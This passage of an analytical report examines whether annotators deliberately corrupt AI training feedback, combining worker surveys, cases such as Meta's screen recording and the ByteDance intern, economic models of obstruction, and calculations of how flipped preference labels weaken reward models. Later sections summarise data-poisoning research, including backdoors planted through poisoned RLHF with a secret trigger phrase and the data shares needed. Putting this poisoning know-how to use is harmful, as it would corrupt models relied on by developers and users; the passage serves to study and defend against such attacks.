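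Gartner's definition of sabotage includes secretly using unapproved tools, and pretending to go along with AI, or to be bad at using it, while working as before. It also includes distorting the instructions given to an AI system, or leaving out data it needs, so that the results get worse. Distorting an instruction is at least similar to entering the wrong answer in a preference comparison, and leaving out data is a form of withholding. A developer would fear both, but Lee's article has no figure for how many employees do either.

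A larger number attributed to Gartner is harder to use. In *47% of Workers Resist AI, Billions in Investments Fail*, an article for a small trade site, Blake (2026) reports that 47% of workers who are expected to use AI actively resist it, based on 11,838 workers in 40 countries. Gartner (2026) describes an early 2026 survey of 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries, which may be the same survey. Blake does not say what counted as resistance but mentions quiet non-adoption and informal workarounds among the results of resistance.

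Other surveys have similar totals and the same difficulty. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that half of the 1,005 American workers Software Finder surveyed in June 2026 described themselves as actively resisting new AI tools. Fear of becoming replaceable was a reason for 45%. Another 13% had pretended to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand. An employer that judged the tool by those workers' results would credit it with human work and overrate it.

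Open refusal can be very common where workers feel most threatened. Lee cites a Korean survey of 169 union members at the customer centre of the national health insurer, in which 88.8% thought AI would eliminate their job and 78.1% tended to refuse when the company asked them to use AI. The sample is small, and union members may be more willing to refuse than other staff. Like the people who turned down $10 for their data in the experiment by Cullen, Li and Li, these workers mostly refused where their employer could see it.

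### Meta's recordings of its employees

In April 2026 Meta began recording employees' screens and keystrokes to collect AI training data. Employees petitioned against the recording, and by June the company had backed down. Business Standard reported that it suspended the programme.

The recording, the protest and the retreat are publicly documented, but there is no confirmed report that any employee falsified activity to spoil the data. Stories about AI sabotage include this case, though the motive for the petition is less certain than that might suggest. Some employees may have feared they were training their replacements, but people who expect to keep their jobs may also object when their employer stores everything they type, including private messages.

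The petition probably deprived Meta of more data than a few employees typing nonsense would have spoiled, since a suspended programme collects no data from anyone. The data Meta had already collected may still be genuine, but it may be incomplete if employees moved sensitive or difficult work off the recorded machines, as some participants in the Cullen survey said they would do under monitoring. A developer that bought such recordings would want to know what employees were told and when, because the gaps could start on that date.

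Meta's employees could act together and petition a named employer, but a contractor who works alone at home for a client she cannot name has no obvious way to do the same. She can decline the project and lose the income, or carry on. Contractors might therefore be more tempted than employees to resist covertly, though neither the Meta case nor any of the surveys tests this.

### The OpenAI contractors

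A group of contractors who produced training data for OpenAI lost that work in 2026, and the stated reason was that they had used AI to produce the data. OpenAI did not get what it had paid for, but there is no public evidence that the contractors wanted to harm its models or feared that the models would replace them.

A much simpler possible motive is to earn more, since a contractor paid a fixed sum per task can do many more tasks if an AI system writes the answers. The Mercor contractors who used AI to rate AI outputs took the same shortcut. Their work counts as careless under the definitions used here, even though they knew they were breaking a rule, because they aimed to save effort.

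The damage can still resemble that of withholding. If the lawyer asks a chatbot to write the hospital's clause and submits the result as her own, the draft may be competent and may even include the exemption for data leaks. But it will contain nothing she learned in practice that was not already in the chatbot.

The case also shows that AI use is easier to detect than deliberately poor feedback. A company can look for AI use with monitoring software or by comparing submissions with typical AI text, and it can enforce a ban without proving a motive. A contractor who deliberately chooses the worse of two drafts leaves no such trace. Public records are therefore likely to show more dismissals for AI use than for deliberately poor feedback, even if the latter is more common.

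### The ByteDance intern

The best-known accusation of sabotage inside an AI company came from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, it said that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of a model for a research project, and that it had dismissed the intern in August. Posts online claimed that the interference had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those claims seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products were not affected. In November, Chinese media reported that the company was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

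Most public information about the case comes from ByteDance, which was a party to the dispute, and the intern reportedly denied responsibility. Chinese media suggested that the motive was a quarrel over computing resources, but ByteDance did not confirm this. Nobody suggested that the intern expected the model to take over an intern's job.

The intern also allegedly used a method unavailable to annotators, who can only submit answers. Tampering with the training process itself requires access to the company's code and machines. The case is evidence that a person inside an AI company may try to ruin a model out of a grievance, but it has little bearing on whether a lawyer would enter false preferences to protect her income.

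### Artists who alter their own images

The case of visual artists is closer in motive, because many say that image generators threaten their living. In January 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program designed to spoil training data. It changes an image in ways people barely notice but that can teach an image-generating model false associations. The team reported 250,000 downloads within five days.

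Nobody has counted how many of those downloads led to altered images in a training set. The artists' circumstances also differ from an annotator's, and the difference probably matters to the people involved. Developers had copied the artists' work from the internet without asking or paying, and the Chicago team presented the program as a way to make unlicensed copying expensive. An annotator has agreed to supply data for money, so giving false answers would break a promise. Still, the large number of downloads suggests that some skilled workers are willing to corrupt training data deliberately.

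### No confirmed case of spoiled labels

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of an annotator deliberately giving bad labels because the resulting system threatened their job. In the interviews with contractors who fear replacement, none of them admitted to doing this.

A case becomes public only if someone notices that the answers are bad, the developer establishes that the annotator knew better and meant to do harm, and someone involved discloses it. The developer cannot establish either knowledge or intent from the answers alone. The annotator will rarely want to disclose the sabotage, the data company has customers who might leave, and the developer has little to gain from announcing that its training data was corrupt.

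Some invented numbers give an idea of how much the silence is worth. Suppose developers notice one case in five, prove intent in one in five of those, and one proven case in eight reaches the public. Each case then has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming known. If the cases are independent and there have been n of them, the chance that none is known is 0.995^n:

- with 5 cases, 98%
- with 100 cases, 61%
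- with 1,000 cases, less than 1%

On these assumptions, the lack of publicly known cases is strong evidence against there having been a thousand, but only very weak evidence for five rather than a hundred. A hundred cases would be about one for every 300 professionals who work on Mercor's platform in a given week. If each case instead had a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming known, there would be a 61% chance that none of a thousand cases became known.

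The lack of reported cases is not evidence that annotators are sabotaging AI either. There would be no reports if saboteurs were good at avoiding detection, but also if annotators were honest. There are some reasons to expect leaks if sabotage were widespread. Journalists have been looking for stories about it all year, contractors talk to each other online, and a coordinated effort would need many people to keep a secret. Those reasons apply much less to a single expert who quietly gives worse answers than she could.

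Data companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many annotators they dismiss each year and why, with separate counts for AI use, careless answers and suspected bad faith. The count for suspected bad faith would miss anyone the companies didn't catch, but it would be based on people who do this work.

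## When a worker gains by giving poor feedback

There is no confirmed case to learn from, but a developer can still work out which of its annotators would gain by giving poor feedback. A lawyer who fears that the model she trains will replace her may still lose money by giving it poor feedback, because she would risk her current pay for a delay that her few hundred comparisons can hardly cause. A lawyer in another position might gain thousands of dollars. Economists have recently modelled choices of this kind, and although their models remain untested on annotators, they show fairly clearly which features of a job matter.

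### An employee who trains her replacement

*Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) considers one firm and one worker, who has three options. She can shirk, collecting her wage and producing nothing. She can do the work and cooperate, so that an AI system learns the job from her. Or she can do the work and obstruct, so that the firm gets its output but the system learns nothing. The paper's examples of obstruction are leaving out context when diagnosing a problem, leaving exceptions unlabelled, and dealing with customers on unrecorded channels. All of these withhold information, but the same reasoning applies to a worker who enters false feedback, as long as her ordinary output doesn't suffer.

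This analysis builds on a 1984 model by Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz, which doesn't involve AI. In their model, a firm that can't watch a worker all the time pays her more than the minimum she would accept, so that she has something to lose if she is fired. Economists use the word "rent" for how much better off she is with the job than without it, counting all future months.

The size of the rent follows from a comparison she could make at any moment. Let c be what effort costs her per month, in the sense of the smallest sum that would make up for the trouble, and let λ be the monthly rate at which the firm detects shirking. While she shirks she saves c a month, but at rate λ she loses the job and with it her rent, V. She therefore works only if

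λ × V ≥ c, or V ≥ c / λ

A firm that pays no more than it must will set her wage so that V equals c / λ.

In an invented example, the hospital's contracts lawyer is an employee whose effort costs her $2,000 a month. If she shirked, the hospital would take four months on average to notice, so λ is 0.25 and her rent is $8,000. If she discounts the future at 1% a month, the hospital has to pay her $2,080 a month. Of this, $2,000 covers her effort, and the other $80, paid indefinitely, has a present value of $8,000. Her pay and rent here are the amounts above her next-best option, which the model sets at zero.

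Now the hospital installs an AI system that will learn her job in twelve months on average if she cooperates. Training finishes at a monthly rate m of 1/12, and her job ends when it does. A shirker teaches the system nothing, so she avoids that ending as well as saving the effort. The lawyer now works only if

λ × V ≥ c + m × V, or V ≥ c / (λ − m)

Dismissal is a weaker threat to someone whose job will end anyway, so the hospital has to raise her rent to $12,000, which requires a wage of $3,120. Gans and Landry reach the odd conclusion that the worker gains from the system built to replace her, in this case by $4,000.

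The higher wage deters shirking but not necessarily obstruction. Obstructing takes as much effort as cooperating, so its only benefit to her is that training never finishes, and its only risk is that the hospital finds out and dismisses her. Since she loses the same job either way, she will obstruct if training would end the job sooner, on average, than detection would. Gans and Landry call this the obstruction limit. If the hospital would need eighteen months to notice that she was keeping her fallback wording out of the recorded files, it can't train the system in twelve without giving her a reason to obstruct. It has to slow the training down or notice obstruction sooner.

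A rent limit on training speed also applies, even to a firm that would spot obstruction immediately. Faster training further weakens the threat of dismissal, so the worker's rent rises, and beyond some speed it rises by more than the project's value does. Suppose the finished system does the lawyer's work at no running cost. Cutting the training time from twelve months to six makes the project worth about $10,100 more, because her costly effort ends sooner, but it raises her rent by $12,000, so the hospital loses about $1,900. On these figures, the hospital's best training time would be a little over eight months if obstruction were no problem.

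| Arrangement | Average training time | Monthly wage | Worker's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | $2,080 | $8,000 |
| AI, wage only | 18 months | $2,674 | $10,286 |
| AI, wage only | 12 months | $3,120 | $12,000 |
| AI, wage only | 6 months | $6,240 | $24,000 |
| AI, with $8,000 on completion | Any of these | $2,080 | $8,000 |

If training took four months or less, no wage would be high enough, since a shirker would keep the job at least as long as an honest worker. The firm would then hire nobody and the system would never learn, so AI can eliminate a job without automating it. A system that learns slowly can instead create a job that pays more than the worker produces, because she is also training a system that is valuable to the firm.

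Annotation looks like an extreme case of such a job. A lawyer who compares drafts all day produces nothing else that the developer could sell, so she can't give deliberately poor feedback and remain productive. She can only appear productive, and how long she can keep that up depends on how well the developer can judge her answers.

The firms in the model foresee all of this and train AI slowly enough that no worker obstructs. If real firms were equally well informed, an outsider would see AI arriving slowly and no spoiled data. A real firm that overestimates its ability to detect obstruction will train too fast and get some spoiled data.

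### A bonus on completion

The last row of the table shows Gans and Landry's remedy. The hospital promises to pay the lawyer $8,000, the value of her job to her without AI, on the day the system is finished. She then loses nothing when training ends her job, so she has no reason to prolong the training. Her wage can go back to $2,080, and the hospital can train the system as fast as the technology allows. A smaller bonus still lets the hospital train somewhat faster than it could with wages alone.

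The promise works only if the lawyer believes it, but a firm gains by denying that a particular worker's cooperation completed the system. The hospital could tell her that the system learned mostly from its supplier's other customers, or that it needs another year. She would struggle to disprove either claim, particularly after leaving. The lump sum offered to soccer-ball cutters in Sialkot was easier to believe, because a cutter earned it by showing the owner a working die. For a drafting model, the lawyer and the hospital might come close to that arrangement by agreeing beforehand on a test and an outside grader, and by leaving the money with a third party.

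The right bonus is probably also larger than the model implies. In the model, a worker is equally badly off whether the firm dismisses her or automates her job. But a system that can draft one hospital's contracts can probably draft another's. A lawyer dismissed for obstruction might find similar work elsewhere, but she might not if her specialty has been automated, and a bonus of $8,000 would not make up for that.

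### Protecting the next wage negotiation

In experiments, Cullen and colleagues found that workers withheld data. They explain this with a different model, in which the worker keeps her job but has to renegotiate her pay once the AI has learned from her.

There are two periods. In each, the firm agrees a wage with every worker separately, and each worker then decides how much of her knowledge to use where the firm can record it. The first period's records train an AI system. If wage talks fail in the second period, the firm can let the system do the job, so the worker can bargain only over what she adds to it:

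second-period wage = bargaining share × (worker's output − AI's output), but never less than zero

Suppose the lawyer's work is worth $10,000 a month to the hospital and she can bargain for half of whatever she adds. Without AI, she earns $5,000. If the system could produce work worth $6,000 without her, she would add only $4,000 and her wage would fall to $2,000. She can foresee this in the first period, and she will withhold knowledge if hiding it costs her less than the $3,000 a month it might protect. The hospital cannot prevent this by contract because it doesn't yet know what she knows, and it cannot credibly promise to keep her later wage at $5,000.

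When hiding knowledge costs nothing, workers in this model reveal none of it. They produce nothing in the first period, the AI learns nothing, and the firm and every worker end up worse off than if AI did not exist. A firm could then gain by committing never to train on its workers' data. The case is extreme because real workers cannot do their jobs without revealing some of what they know, but a milder version could still leave both sides worse off.

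The two models predict different wages because the bargaining happens at different times in each. Gans and Landry assume that the firm sets pay when it hires the worker, before the system has learned anything, so it has to pay her more to give honest feedback during training. In the other model, pay falls after training because the firm needs her less. Gans and Landry point out that both could happen in one deployment.

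They also disagree about whether managers can detect withholding. In the bargaining model, a worker who withholds knowledge produces less, which a manager could in principle notice. Gans and Landry reply that the methods workers most often choose in surveys, talking off the record and writing thinner documentation, need not reduce output. They cite the 2026 version of the Cullen survey, in which 91% of full-time US workers named at least one thing they could do to limit what their employer records. On this point, their account seems closer to the lawyer's situation, since the hospital still gets a sound clause when she keeps her fallback wording to herself.

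A worker can have either motive only if she knows what the records are for. Before watching the video in the early-2025 survey, only 17% of participants correctly answered both questions about why examples made by experts are valuable for training AI. A contractor hired to train a model knows what the records are for from her first day, but an employee who has never thought about it has no strategic reason to hold back.

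### Who owns the records

US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over the data their work generates. The most popular policy in the Cullen survey was individual ownership of that data. In the model, this policy stops workers from withholding, because a worker whose records improve the AI can charge for them, but it can also leave every worker worse off than if there were no AI.

This happens because the hospital needs each worker's records less when it has everyone else's. Suppose it employs three equally good lawyers, and the system learns as much from one of them as from all three. If one refuses to sell her records, the hospital trains the system on the other two lawyers' records and loses nothing. Her records therefore earn her nothing, and she can bargain only over the $4,000 a month by which the value of her work exceeds the system's. The same is true of the other two,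 and each lawyer who sells weakens the others' bargaining position. Even a lawyer who could capture all the value she added would see her pay fall from $10,000 a month to $4,000.

Under collective ownership, the three workers negotiate with the hospital together. If talks fail, the hospital loses all their records and labour, so it has no alternative. Together, the workers get half of the total output, which includes whatever the AI adds.

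| Arrangement in the second period | Each lawyer's monthly wage if the AI's work is worth $6,000 | If it is worth $12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Hospital owns the records and the lawyers have shared everything | $2,000 | $0 |
| Each lawyer owns her records | $2,000 | $0 |
| The lawyers own the records together | $5,000 | $6,000 |

The figures are invented and illustrate the case in which individual ownership works worst. Cullen and colleagues prove that individual ownership harms everyone when there are at least three equally skilled workers whose knowledge is interchangeable. A worker who knows something her colleagues don't has more to sell. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the March 2026 draft still favours having workers bargain collectively over work data.

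The result for collective ownership also depends on favorable assumptions. The lawyers in the example agree on how to divide the money, though Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that skilled and unskilled workers' data can differ greatly in value. They add that the legal basis is uncertain, because employees create the records with the employer's equipment and intellectual property. The example also assumes that the hospital has no other source for a drafting model. If it can buy one that contractors trained elsewhere, its own lawyers' refusal does it little harm. Collective ownership at one workplace should therefore protect knowledge of particular clients and systems better than knowledge common to a whole profession. A union covering a whole industry can offer broader protection. In 2023, American screen actors won contract terms that stop studios from training AI avatars on film recordings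 without consent.

### Why one contractor gains so little

Neither model describes the typical annotator well, because she is one of hundreds of contractors teaching a system that will be sold to thousands of firms. She can still hope to delay the system, and a calculation with invented numbers suggests how much she could expect to gain by trying.

A lawyer earns $4,000 a month from drafting contracts. She also trains a drafting model for ten hours a week at $90 an hour, as do 299 other lawyers. If she answered badly throughout, there might be a 1 in 400 chance that her answers would delay the model by a month, so her expected gain would be $4,000 / 400, or $10. There might also be a 5% chance that the developer would catch her, which would lose her about $5,000 of training income, or five or six weeks' pay. Her expected loss would be $250, so she would be foolish to do it if she considered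 only money.

Some of these numbers could be badly wrong without changing the answer. She would break even only if her chance of causing the delay were 1 in 16, or if her chance of getting caught fell to 1 in 500. A developer that pays more for honest answers gives her more to lose.

The $10 is small partly because she gets so little of the benefit. If 20,000 lawyers would each keep $4,000 from a month's delay, the expected benefit to all of them is $200,000, but she bears the whole risk. This is a free-rider problem, since each lawyer would rather someone else took the risk. Similarly, in the bargaining model, once a worker's colleagues have taught the AI most of what it needs, she does little further damage to her own wage by sharing what she knows, while hiding it still takes effort.

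Cutting corners is different because she gets all of the benefit herself. If the developer paid by the task, she could use a chatbot to finish ten hours of work in two, saving eight hours worth $720 at her usual rate. The same 5% risk of losing $5,000 might then seem worth taking. A contractor's poor answers are therefore much more likely to come from haste than from sabotage, at least if her motive is money.

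Contractors' accounts to reporters are consistent with this. Katya had already lost her previous work when she joined Mercor, and Peter Valdes-Dapena expected AI to advance whether or not he took part. People who need the income and doubt they can change the outcome have a lot to lose and little to gain by giving bad answers.

However, his reasoning applies better to quitting than to spoiling feedback. If an annotator quits, the developer hires someone else, who will probably answer honestly. If she stays and answers badly, she fills a place that an honest annotator could have had. She still supplies only a small part of the data, but nobody automatically makes up for her bad answers.

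Insecure work also reduces what she has to lose. A lawyer who expects her project to stop within a week, as Katya's did, risks only $900, so her expected loss falls from $250 to $45, unless the data company would also keep her off later projects. The hospital had the same problem with its employee, because dismissal is a weaker deterrent when the job is about to end. The $45 is still more than $10, but a developer that hires and drops people without warning weakens its own protection against poor feedback.

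The calculation leaves out motives such as anger and principle. The artists who downloaded Nightshade could hardly have expected their own few pictures to ruin an image generator. A contractor who feels wronged may accept a small loss to retaliate, so a developer can't identify such a contractor by working out who would profit.

### A few specialists, or many workers acting together

An expert has more influence when few others can supply the data. Suppose only four lawyers teach the model a narrow specialty, and each has a 1 in 4 chance of delaying the model by a month if she gives poor feedback. Her expected gain rises from $10 to $1,000, while her expected loss at $90 an hour is still $250, so poor feedback would now pay.

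Scarce experts usually earn more, so they have more to lose if they are caught. At $400 an hour, the same hours of lost work would cost her about $22,000, and a 5% chance of that is an expected loss of $1,100. But high pay protects the data only when someone can judge it, and the developer will find that harder because the only people who could check her work are the other three specialists. If her chance of getting caught is only 1%, the expected loss drops to about $220.

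She may do better by asking for more money. Cullen and colleagues note that if workers can't withhold data and one worker's data is crucial, the firm might pay her enough at the start to outweigh her lower wage later. An expert whose data is that important can do well by negotiating openly, provided the developer knows how much it needs her.

How easily an outsider can judge the work matters for employees too. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) studies workers who train an AI copy of themselves and may accept a worse copy to preserve their bargaining power. A worker has the most reason to train the copy well when a non-expert can tell good output from bad and a person can do little to improve what the AI produces. Contract drafting seems nearly the opposite. The hospital's managers can't see that an exemption is missing, and a lawyer can put it back in two minutes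 and charge for doing so.

Workers who act together escape part of the free-rider problem. If all 300 contractors answered badly and their effects added up, each would gain 300 times $10, or $3,000, against an expected loss of $250. The effect might be larger, since no honest majority would outweigh the bad answers. The developer would also struggle to dismiss all of them without stopping the project. *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption* (2025) models workers who decide whether to make the effort to find out if a new technology is good. It similarly assumes that an employee's chance of losing her job after a failure can depend on how many others may fail too.

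But each contractor could break the agreement, answer honestly, and keep nearly all of the benefit. She would give up only her own $10 and avoid the $250 risk. A group that agrees to spoil data therefore needs a way to enforce the agreement. The men at the Hawthorne Works could enforce theirs because they shared a room and could punish anyone who broke it. Contractors at home can't normally see one another's answers. Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, study workplaces where employees observe each other's effort, which a firm can use to keep them working. A group could use the same visibility to enforce an agreement against the firm.

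A group that well organised has less need to resist in secret. The more than 1,600 Meta employees who signed the petition against recording had no need to falsify anything. A developer that refuses to deal with groups of annotators may leave them no way to resist except covertly.

### Where the motive is strongest and weakest

A developer can use the questions below to decide where to check data most carefully and where to offer workers better terms. The questions describe a worker's position, which is not evidence against the worker, because most annotators with a strong motive to give poor feedback may still answer honestly.

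| Question about the worker's position | Motive is stronger if | Motive is weaker if |
|---|---|---|
| What does she lose if the system works? | Most of her income, soon, with no similar work elsewhere | A small or distant part of it, or she will operate the system herself |
| How much of the data depends on her? | She is one of a handful of specialists | She is one of hundreds |
| Who can judge her answers? | Only a few other experts, who rarely look | A non-expert or a computer |
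| What does she lose if caught? | A project that is about to end | Long, well-paid work and future projects |
| What does she receive if the system succeeds? | Nothing, or a bonus she doesn't expect to see | A bonus she can verify, or a share in jointly owned data |
| Can she act with others? | They can see each other's answers, and the developer won't negotiate | She works alone, or a group can bargain openly for her |

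## How much poor feedback it takes to damage a trained model

How much bad feedback a worker must give to harm a model depends heavily on how that feedback is distributed. In one experiment, researchers reversed 10% of preference comparisons at random, and the accuracy of the resulting reward model barely changed. In another, reversing 10% according to a simple pattern removed most of what a different model would have learned. In a third, about 5% was enough to plant a hidden harmful behaviour, although the attacker had advantages that most contractors lack.

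### Random, systematic and targeted errors

Random errors, such as a lawyer sometimes clicking the wrong button, are equally likely on every comparison. Systematic errors depend on what the drafts contain. If the lawyer is in a hurry and always picks the more readable draft, she will be wrong mainly when that draft lacks something important. Targeted errors are answers that someone falsifies to give the model a particular fault.

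These terms describe the pattern of the errors, which is weak evidence of the motive. Careless work can be random or systematic. Honest disagreement often looks systematic, since a lawyer who believes that suppliers never sign the exemption for data leaks will mark it down every time. Deliberately poor feedback can take any of the three forms. For example, a resentful lawyer might answer at random.

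### What flips do to a preference

Suppose honest lawyers prefer draft A to draft B with probability p, and the flip rate is e, so that a share e of the recorded answers are the reverse of the honest ones. The data can then show a preference for A in two ways. Either a lawyer preferred A and her answer stands, which has probability (1 − e)p, or she preferred B and the answer is reversed, which has probability e(1 − p). Adding the two gives the preference that the developer observes:

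p' = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If four in five lawyers prefer A and the flip rate is 10%, p is 0.8 and p' is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74. A reward model fitted to many such answers sets the gap between the two scores at ln(p' / (1 − p')), the inverse of the earlier sigmoid formula. The flipped answers reduce the gap from 1.39 to 1.05, so the reward model still favours A, but less strongly.

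Subtracting one half from both sides shows when the direction changes:

p' − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

A flip rate of 10% reduces the preference's distance from an even split by 20%, and a flip rate of 30% reduces it by 60%. At 50% the split is even, and above that the reward model learns the opposite of what honest lawyers think. This 50% threshold is the same for strong and weak preferences.

If the flip rate is below 50%, a developer can make up for random flips by collecting more answers. When five lawyers compare the same two drafts and each chooses A with probability p = 0.8, the majority will choose A about 94% of the time if no answers are flipped. To match that reliability, the developer would need nine answers at a flip rate of 10% and 41 at a flip rate of 30%.

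### The same flips in a small field

All of this assumes that the flips are spread evenly, but people who flip answers work in particular fields. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, of which 5,000 (5%) concern contracts, and p is 0.8 everywhere. Someone flips 3,000 answers, or 3% of the data. Spread over the whole data set, these flips would lower the preference from 0.80 to 0.78, which hardly matters. If all of them concern contracts, the flip rate in that field is 60%, and the observed preference is

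0.6 + (1 − 1.2) × 0.8 = 0.44

The reward model would then slightly favour the worse contract. The average preference over all 100,000 comparisons is 0.782 in both cases, so a developer that looked only at that average couldn't tell the two cases apart.

The number of experts in a field therefore matters more than the size of the whole data set. The table shows what happens if some lawyers flip every answer, the others answer honestly, and each supplies the same amount of data.

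| Lawyers who flip every answer | Flip rate in the field | Observed preference for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| One of 300 | 0.3% | 0.80 | 1.37 |
| One of four | 25% | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Two of four | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Three of four | 75% | 0.35 | −0.62 |

One hostile lawyer among 300 has almost no effect, but one among four removes more than half of the reward gap. The preference reverses only if more than half of the answers in the field are flipped, which takes three of the four lawyers if they share the work equally. If a developer relies on a single specialist, that person can reverse the preference alone.

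The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the field separately from others. But what a model learns about leases or loan agreements may help it with supply contracts, so honest data from neighbouring fields could offset some of the flips. That data would help least with what only the specialists know, and the developer presumably hired them for that knowledge.

### Experiments with random flips

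*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) randomly reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of about 161,000 training pairs from HH-RLHF, a public data set of preference comparisons released by Anthropic. Wu trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses fell by half when about 16% of pairs were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula above predicts this halving at 22% when p is 0.8, so the simple theory gives about the right size of effect.

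Accuracy, meaning how often the reward model ranks a test pair as the annotators did, was much less sensitive. At a flip rate of 10%, the smaller model lost only 0.9 percentage points. Such a small loss is expected if flips weaken preferences without reversing them, but a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the damage. The model trained with 10% flips ordered about 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original data. As the flip rate rose to 30%, reward model scores also depended more on response length.

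To see how this would affect finished outputs, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each damaged reward model to pick the best. The reward model trained on the original data then scored the chosen responses. At a flip rate of 50%, they were no better than ones picked at random. The damaged reward model's scores still rose as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the selection was working.

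The data already contained errors before Wu flipped any answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF are wrong. When Wu asked 50 people to judge pairs from the same data set, they agreed with the recorded answers only 56% of the time. Some of this is probably honest disagreement, because people can reasonably prefer different replies. Developers have still trained useful models on data with far more doubtful answers than a few hostile annotators could add.

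Annotators may not notice when their own answers are wrong. In 200 trials, Wu showed participants the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why it was better. They failed to point out the switch 91% of the time. Wu also cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, another widely used preference data set. No one was hiding the bug, but people found it only months after the data set's release, by inspecting the data by hand. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

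Random errors also did limited damage in other experiments. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) studies reward models that learn from graded ratings. Replacing 25% of the ratings with random ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 84.3% to 80.4%. Random replacement is milder than flipping 25% of the answers, because a random rating often favors the better response by chance.

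*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated comparisons, of which 33.6% differed from a perfectly consistent judge's answer. More data still improved the models along the same mathematical trend, although the theory predicts that the trend takes more comparisons to appear. The simulated judges erred mostly on pairs of similar quality, as honest people do. A hostile lawyer may choose the worse answer even when the difference is obvious, so the result is less reassuring about her than the percentage suggests.

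### Errors that follow a pattern

More data doesn't correct errors that all bias the model in the same direction. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared flipping preference labels at random with flipping them according to response length, so that the data seemed to favour shorter responses. They used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. The model ranked 63.3% of test pairs correctly without added flips and 62.3% with 10% random flips, but only 51.7% with 10% length-dependent flips, which is little better than guessing.

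The figures are somewhat erratic, since the model did slightly better with 20% length-dependent flips than with 10%. But the difference from random flips is too large to dismiss. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise finds that when the chance of a flip depends on the example, models trained with DPO deteriorate quickly as the flip rate rises.

Wu found that even at a fixed error rate of 30%, the damage depended on which pairs had flipped labels. Concentrating the flips on one kind of pair nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while concentrating them on another kind left most of it intact. The smaller model changed its ranking of 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second.

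Systematic errors in ratings can also be harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* includes a test in which all the ratings shifted, as if the raters had become stricter or more generous. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, close to the 84.3% without any shift. A lawyer who gives every draft two points less than her colleagues do still ranks the drafts in the same order.

A contractor doesn't need technical skill to produce a harmful pattern of errors. If a tired lawyer consistently chooses the draft that is quicker to read, her errors may do more damage than an angry colleague's random answers. A developer that looks only for deliberately poor feedback could therefore miss the more harmful errors.

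### Attacks with a chosen goal

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on hostile annotators. The experiment tested whether they could use RLHF to plant a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Rando and Tramèr altered part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, and used it to train language models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

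The reward model was easy to corrupt. Altering 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, cut its accuracy at recognising the safer response from about 75% to 44% when the phrase was present. Without the phrase, accuracy stayed normal even when 10% of the data was altered, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem.

The finished language model was more resistant. The hidden behaviour survived all of RLHF only when Rando and Tramèr altered about 5% of the data, or 3% if it only had to work on one topic. Altering 3% was also enough when they ran the last stage of training twice, although the effect was weaker. The larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. If 300 annotators each produced the same amount of data, one or two of them would produce 0.5% of it, and 15 would produce 5%.

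The result for a single topic partly supports the concentration example. The attack worked well on the chosen topic and had little effect on others, so a model can learn something wrong about one subject while behaving normally elsewhere. But the required share fell only from 5% to 3%, which suggests that attacks on a single topic do not always succeed with very little poor feedback.

Later work considers attackers who can see the whole labelled data set. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) calculated the smallest number of answers such an attacker would have to flip to steer a model to a chosen result. They assumed that the attacker could change only the answers, which they consider the most realistic case. They found that seeing the whole data set often lets an attacker get the same result with fewer flips, particularly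 when the data set is large compared with the number of features the reward model uses. A larger data set is therefore not automatically safer against this kind of attacker.

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 102,000 safety-related comparisons and reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Reversing the preference in a small, selected share of the comparisons substantially lowered the reward models' safety scores but left their scores on ordinary chat almost unchanged. Selecting those comparisons required the full data set and access to the internal workings of a reward model.

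| Experiment or analysis | What the attacker knows and controls | Would a disgruntled contractor have this? |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips (Wu) | Nothing beyond her own answers | Yes, but she would need a large share of the answers |
| Length-dependent flips (Cho, Kim and Kim) | The drafts in front of her | Yes, but again only for her share |
| Hidden behaviour (Rando and Tramèr) | She writes her own prompts, nobody checks her answers, and the developer reuses the prompts in later training | Only on some projects |
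| Fewest possible flips (Kusaka and colleagues) | She can change only answers but sees the whole labelled data set | No, she normally sees only her own tasks |
| Selected safety data (Shi and colleagues) | The whole data set and the inside of a reward model | No |

A contractor's aims are also likely to be different. The lawyer who fears for her income wants the model to draft worse contracts for everyone, whereas a hidden behaviour does nothing until someone uses the secret phrase. The 0.5% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of bad answers that would ruin a drafting model. An engineer inside the company might have the access that the two strongest attacks require, but that is more a computer security problem than a feedback problem.

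### Demonstrations and rubrics

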